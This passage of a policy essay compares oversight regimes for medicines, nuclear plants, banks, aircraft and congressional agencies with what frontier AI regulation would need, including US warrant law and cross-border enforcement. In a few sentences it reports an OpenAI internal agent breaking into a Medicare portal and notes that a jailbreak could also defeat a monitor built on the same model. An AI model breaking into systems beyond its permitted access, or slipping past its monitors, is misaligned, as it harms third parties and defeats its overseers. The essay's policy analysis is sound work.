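Most of the evidence on inspection and complaints comes from industries that governments regulated long before frontier AI existed, so some of it may not apply to AI developers. Even the comparison between the two comes from political scientists, who first used it to explain how the US Congress oversees government agencies.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

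*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argued that Congress preferred "fire alarm" oversight of agencies to "police patrol" oversight. Legislators conduct a police patrol when they examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. In a fire alarm system, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups check the agency's decisions and complain. The paper was a reply to the many scholars who thought in the early 1980s that Congress neglected its duty to oversee agencies.

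McCubbins and Schwartz gave three reasons why alarms are more efficient for legislators than patrols. Legislators on patrol waste time on decisions that bother nobody. They also check only a small sample, so they miss decisions that do upset voters. With alarms, the people who complain do much of the work of finding the problem. Alarms also help when a law is vague, because legislators may not know what they count as a violation until somebody complains.

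These reasons apply to politicians who want credit from voters. A fault that nobody complains about does such a politician very little harm, but it could be the most important one an AI regulator has to find.

Congress can also require agencies to make their decisions public. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) explains that administrative procedures give private groups chances to report agencies that ignore what Congress wanted. For example, American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. No law requires an AI developer to publish its plan and invite comments before giving an internal agent more permissions.

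### Would anyone raise the alarm about AI?

Complaint-based oversight of AI developers works only if people notice the harm, are willing and organised enough to complain, and can still get help afterwards.

People do notice some harms. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which examines how organisations respond to reported AI incidents, describes how Detroit's police changed their use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. But this changed how the police used the software, not necessarily how the company that made it behaved. Among incidents where the developer and user of a system are known and different, 37% involve a government body that used the system and harmed the public. A regulator of AI developers might never hear about such cases.

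People are also more likely to complain about some decisions than others. Cameron and Gordon describe research by the economist Canice Prendergast on biased complainants. Students complain about unexpectedly low grades but not unexpectedly high ones, and people complain when an agency refuses them a benefit but not when it grants one by mistake. AI users probably behave the same way. A student will complain if a chatbot refuses to answer a harmless chemistry question, but a criminal won't if it helps him break into a hospital's network. An official who read only users' complaints could conclude that safeguards are too strict.

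Campaign groups can correct some of this bias by complaining on behalf of people who have not noticed a risk. However, Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies are less transparent than federal ones and that watchdog groups and the press follow them less closely. The main American laws on frontier developers are state laws, so few people may notice if a state regulator ignores a good complaint.

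Groups can also complain too much. Cameron and Gordon describe a model in which a judge dissents so often over small points that the higher court starts to ignore the dissents. In their own analysis of elections, they find that alarms from a politician's challengers can be very informative, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort. A complaint about a chatbot can be that easy to check if the user attaches the conversation, but a complaint about an internal model usually cannot be unless officials have the power to inspect the company.

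Finally, fire-alarm oversight begins when something has gone really wrong, according to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016). This is acceptable for harms that a government can reverse. For example, an agency that wrongly refused someone a pension can pay it later with interest. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points out that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in AI models, and that it is difficult to prevent people from misusing a released model or to stop the abilities from spreading. If a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them, a recall order will not retrieve every copy.

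Alarms therefore suit AI harms that people can see and a government can reverse, and the most serious ones may be neither.

### Medicines

If complaint-based oversight is not enough, lawmakers can copy an inspection system from another sector, but each such system relies on conditions that AI may not meet.

Drug regulators approve a fixed product for a stated use. They rely on trials with *endpoints*, which are outcomes that the researchers choose in advance, such as survival after five years. The company cannot sell the drug until it has produced this evidence, so officials do not have to search for it.

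In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell considered whether an agency could approve frontier models the way the FDA approves drugs. They thought a simple copy would fit badly because the product is hard to define and nobody knows the full range of possible harms or how likely they are. Harm can also spread to people who never used the model, and responsibility for the finished system is divided among many companies. Carpenter and Ezell were more hopeful about the long term, because regulators could learn from other AI rules and from better tests.

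*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval, though it also says governments should prepare first. It notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI or machine learning. Approval can therefore work for software that learns from data. A program that looks for tumours in scans has a stated use, and researchers can compare its answers with biopsies. Its maker can get approval in advance for some kinds of update.

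A general-purpose model has no single use to test. There is also no acceptable way to run a trial for the worst harms, because researchers would have to give the model to half of a group of would-be terrorists and compare the deaths each half caused. Researchers can instead give volunteers a harmless substitute task, but then they have to judge how well the results predict a real attack.

One part of drug law would transfer well to AI. Before an American company first gives a new drug to people, even in a small trial, it must send its plans to the FDA and wait 30 days, and the agency can stop the trial, so oversight begins years before the drug goes on sale. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts much of what happens before release. A similar rule for AI could require developers to give notice before they allow a new model wide access to their internal computer systems.

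### Nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors have a physical site to visit and an agreed measure of danger, *core damage frequency*, which is an estimate of how often a reactor will have an accident that damages its core. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the reactor's parts. If a reactor has two cooling pumps and each fails to start once in 100 attempts, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts, as long as the failures are independent.

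The US benchmark is about one such accident per 10,000 years of operation for each reactor, or roughly one per century across the country's 94 or so reactors. Accidents this rare don't give officials enough cases to check the rate, so they have to rely on things they can test, such as whether the pumps start.

Engineers cannot yet do this calculation for a frontier model because they cannot divide the model into parts with known failure rates. Its safeguards may also fail together. A trick that gets a model to break its rules might also defeat a monitoring system built on the same model.

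*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defends the nuclear comparison on the grounds that training a frontier model takes huge, expensive and visible data centres, and that very few companies make the equipment. Each type of equipment under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

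Belfield suggests that developers notify the government before a large training run and eventually submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear operators already submit safety cases for their plants. Inspectors could also visit data centres to check that nobody has tampered with the chips. In another proposal he describes, auditors would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late reply might mean that the chip was busy with a training run the company had not declared.

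These checks could detect a large training run in progress, but not what the resulting model can do. A finished model is also much easier to move than a reactor. Belfield concedes that his proposals become less compelling if algorithms improve greatly or developers learn to spread training over many sites.

### Banks

Bank supervisors have numbers that they can compare across banks and check against events, but AI regulators cannot check a developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe against events in the same way. The best-known banking measure is the capital ratio. Another is *value at risk*, the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a bank reports a one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. If it loses more than that on 20 days in a year, supervisors know that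 its estimate is wrong.

Bank supervisors can also take away things that banks rely on. A bank needs a licence, and it benefits from deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank. A frontier AI developer in the United States or the EU needs no licence to train a model and gets no comparable support.

Legislators could fairly easily supply this condition. Wills proposes barring companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Belfield would let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they comply with the rules. Under either proposal, officials could penalize a company by withholding permission, which even a rich company could not treat as a cost of doing business.

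### Aircraft

An aviation regulator approves a *type design*, and every aircraft of that type must match it, so officials can learn about thousands of aircraft by testing a few. The manufacturer needs approval for major changes, although an important change can still miss proper review, as happened with the 737 MAX.

Copies of an AI model are more alike than any two aircraft, because their weights are identical. But a model's abilities also depend on how people use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that powerful systems now combine several models with other software. They also describe OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which performed better on many tasks with more time to think. A customer with a larger computing budget could therefore get a more capable system than the one officials had tested, without anyone changing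 the model.

Regulators could approve a model only within stated limits on its tools and thinking time, much as they approve an aircraft with a maximum speed. That could work while the developer runs the model on its own computers, but not after the weights become public.

The table sets out the conditions that make inspection work in each sector.

| Sector | Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
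| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicines | A fixed product | Partly: a developer can freeze the weights, but tools and thinking time change what the model can do |
| Medicines | A stated use | No for general-purpose models; yes for some products built on them |
| Medicines | Trial endpoints | For some harms, such as wrong medical answers, but not for catastrophes |
| Nuclear plants | A physical site | Partly: training needs large data centres, but copies can run elsewhere |
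| Nuclear plants | An agreed measure of accident risk | No |
| Banks | Capital ratios | No equivalent |
| Banks | A licence | No, but legislators could create one |
| Banks | State support that officials can withdraw | Mostly no; access to chips could be a substitute |
| Aircraft | A type design that stays the same | Partly: copies are identical, but developers release new versions often |

### When American officials need a warrant

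The Fourth Amendment also limits how far American lawmakers can copy these inspection systems. It protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, so inspectors generally need a warrant if a company refuses to let them in.

The Supreme Court applied this rule to workplace safety in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), after the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away an OSHA inspector who had no warrant. But the court made such warrants fairly easy to get. Officials do not need evidence of a violation if they can show that they chose the company under a neutral plan. Choosing companies by lottery would help them show that.

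"Closely regulated" industries are the main exception. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a junkyard that dismantled cars, the court set out three conditions for inspecting such a business without a warrant. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Invalidates Los Angeles Law Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* (2015) summarises them:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
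- It needs inspections without warrants to achieve its aim.
- The law provides an adequate substitute for a warrant.

To meet the third condition, a law must tell owners to expect inspections and limit officials' discretion over when, where and what they search. That limit conflicts with flexible supervision, in which officials decide for themselves what to examine.

In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. The city had allowed police to inspect hotels' guest registers on demand and to arrest owners who refused. The court struck the rule down by five votes to four (Little, *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*). Outside closely regulated industries, a business must normally have the chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before complying (Constitutional Law Reporter,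 *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*). The court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards (US Supreme Court, 2015).

The court left hotels off that list partly because nothing about running one poses a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". An AI developer would find it harder to claim that its business poses no such risk after its agents had broken into other organisations' computers. But the court also worried that a narrow exception could grow so broad that the rule would rarely apply, and Proskauer's summary stresses an industry's history of government oversight. Frontier AI has very little such history, since California's law took effect only in January 2026.

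AI's short history of regulation might not rule out inspections without a warrant. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Supreme Court said it would be absurd to look only at how long the government had regulated an industry, because new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could then never qualify for the exception to the warrant requirement. Lower courts also still apply the exception beyond the four industries the Supreme Court has recognized. In *Phillip Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed inspections of a massage business without a warrant. That court covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters.

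AI developers probably would not qualify for the exception today, because no American law yet regulates them in enough detail. Congress could improve the chances by passing a detailed inspection law, but officials could learn a great deal without the exception. The US Supreme Court said in *Patel* that its ruling did not affect duties to keep records, or searches with consent or an administrative warrant. A judge can issue such a warrant without telling the company first, so surprise visits would remain possible. Officials who demand records instead would have to give the company time to object.

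### Developers in other countries

Most governments have no right to inspect the offices of the leading AI developers, because those developers are in the United States and China. Nuclear regulators do not have this problem, because a nuclear plant is always in the country that regulates it.

A country can still make rules for companies that want to sell there. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that a British law would have to cover foreign companies and could also influence them indirectly, through a hoped-for "London Effect" in which a well-designed national law shapes what companies do elsewhere. A country also has to decide how far to extend its own powers and how far to rely on other governments.

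The threat of losing customers is weaker for internal models. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was not on sale in Australia, so there was nothing to withdraw from the Australian market. Australia could have threatened to withdraw OpenAI's other products, but only after it knew about the breach.

Complaints can cross borders more easily than inspectors. *Police Patrols & Fire Alarms in the NAAEC* (Raustiala, 2004) describes an environmental agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico that allowed anyone in the three countries to complain that one of the governments was failing to enforce its own environmental law. A Mexican group could complain about enforcement in Nova Scotia, for example. From 1995 until Raustiala wrote, people made 43 complaints, and staff completed nine factual records in response. The countries' environment ministers had to approve each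 record before staff prepared it and voted again on whether to publish it, so the governments under scrutiny kept some control over the process.

A similar agreement on AI would let Australians ask why American officials had not acted on a developer's breach, but it would help only if those officials could find out what had happened. Raustiala's example of an international "police patrol" is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a central body inspects member states. Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would certify countries' regulation, with advanced chips going only to countries that passed, though no government could set that up quickly.

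### The case for borrowing anyway

The best defence of the analogies is that AI's lack of agreed measures of risk is itself a reason for supervision. Wills points out that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power, and food and drug safety, where companies know more than officials do. A detailed rule works only if legislators judge the danger correctly when they write it. Supervisors can start by collecting information and spreading good safety practices between developers, and can delay releases later if the risks prove serious. If the risks prove small, companies will have avoided unnecessary rules.

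*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's longer paper, adds that supervision is justified only if it can achieve its aim, so a lack of better options is not enough.

Michael Bennett, who wrote *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, argues that AI companies need the same supervision as banks and nuclear plants, for three reasons:

- Companies learn to satisfy predictable rules without becoming safer.
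- The companies are too complex for an occasional visitor to understand.
- Their safety can deteriorate quickly between scheduled examinations.

He also thinks the cost would be justified, because the stakes are high and only three to six American companies are at the frontier. He is less sure that AI companies are especially likely to game the rules, although the money involved gives them a reason to.

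Bennett also explains how supervisors could work without an agreed measure of risk. The Federal Reserve mainly judges whether a bank has a sound process for managing its risks, and examines the underlying data when a question is especially important or a report looks misleading. An AI supervisor could likewise begin by examining how a developer decides that a model is safe. She could ask for any evidence the company's safety team relies on, or should rely on, and try to repeat a test with a surprising result.

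Bennett admits that companies can still hide things from supervisors. Supervisors depend on records that the company has selected, and two employees can always talk in private. He answers that every other form of regulation has the same problem to a greater degree. That is probably true, but it shows only that supervisors would know more than other regulators, not that they would know enough, as Wills's condition requires.

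The argument about measures is convincing about what officials should examine but weaker about what they should do next. Two competent officials could read the same test results and disagree about whether to delay a release, and the company would struggle to predict the outcome. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had plenty of numbers and still waited too long. Officials without agreed numbers will find it even easier to put off a hard decision.

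The number of AI companies to supervise may not stay small. Bennett notes that AI abilities have become cheaper to reproduce. If dozens of companies could train dangerous models, governments could not afford a supervisory team for each and might have to supervise only the largest closely.

### Doubts about inspecting a model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a law on frontier AI should not be built around models. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Shortly before the governor vetoed it in September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in maths and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

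Computing power is hard to count. Developers often restart failed training runs, and regulators would have to decide whether to count the wasted work. They would face the same question when a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, or to discover a cheaper way of training it. If American states answered these questions differently, the law might cover a model in one state but not the same model in another.

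Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research or computing each year. Officials could then examine everything a company does that affects risk, including how it protects secret algorithms and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. They take no position on how strict the rules should be. Their argument counts against copying the approval process for medicines and aircraft, but supports copying bank supervision, since financial regulators also oversee whole companies whose products change quickly.

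A spending threshold would not cover a small company that removed the safeguards from a powerful model with public weights and spent very little. Some rules about models and their uses would still be necessary, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not rule them out.

### Fear of unchecked discretion

Other critics worry about the supervisors. Wills himself warns that they could act arbitrarily, obstruct useful inventions or leave companies unsure how to comply. Bennett adds that secrecy makes these dangers worse. Supervisors promise confidentiality so that companies will cooperate, but it also stops the public from seeing when supervisors are too lenient or too demanding.

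Officials could also use inspection powers for political ends. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded internal records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He said the answers might have deceived consumers. A government that can demand any record about a model could gain influence over the model's answers to the public about that government.

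Legislators can reduce this danger by confining supervisory powers to severe physical, cyber and biological risks and excluding the political content of a model's answers. They could also require written reasons for each order and allow a quick appeal. These limits would slow supervision, and a company could use appeals to delay a justified order. A reasonable compromise would be emergency orders that take effect at once but expire unless a court confirms them.

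### Which lessons carry over

The lessons from other sectors that apply best to AI are about how people behave. A factory manager who expects an inspector has a reason to tidy up the records, and an auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to please it. These incentives don't depend on what the company makes, so AI developers and their auditors are likely to respond to similar ones. Officials' reluctance to overturn a colleague's judgement is likely to carry over to AI for the same reason.

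Three legal ideas from other sectors also apply to AI. Oversight can begin before a product reaches the market, as in drug law. Regulators can oversee a company as a whole and make its right to operate depend on cooperation, as in bank law. They can also require a safety case, as in nuclear law, in which the company explains why it thinks an activity is safe, even if nobody can yet reliably quantify the risk.

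Rules that depend on a stable product or a trusted number do not fit AI. A single approval before release would be little evidence of how a model behaves after its developer has updated it and customers have given it new tools. A law also could not yet copy the bank rule that forces officials to act when a ratio falls below a fixed level, because nobody knows which ratio to use for AI. Officials can set deadlines for responding to serious findings, but a person will have to decide which findings are serious.

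The effect sizes measured in other sectors do not carry over to AI. Random workplace inspections in California reduced injuries by about 9%, but that figure depends on hazards that managers know how to fix, such as unguarded machines. Some faults in AI models have no known fix, so an inspector who finds such a fault cannot tell the developer how to make the model safe, though the finding can still help officials decide whether to allow a release.
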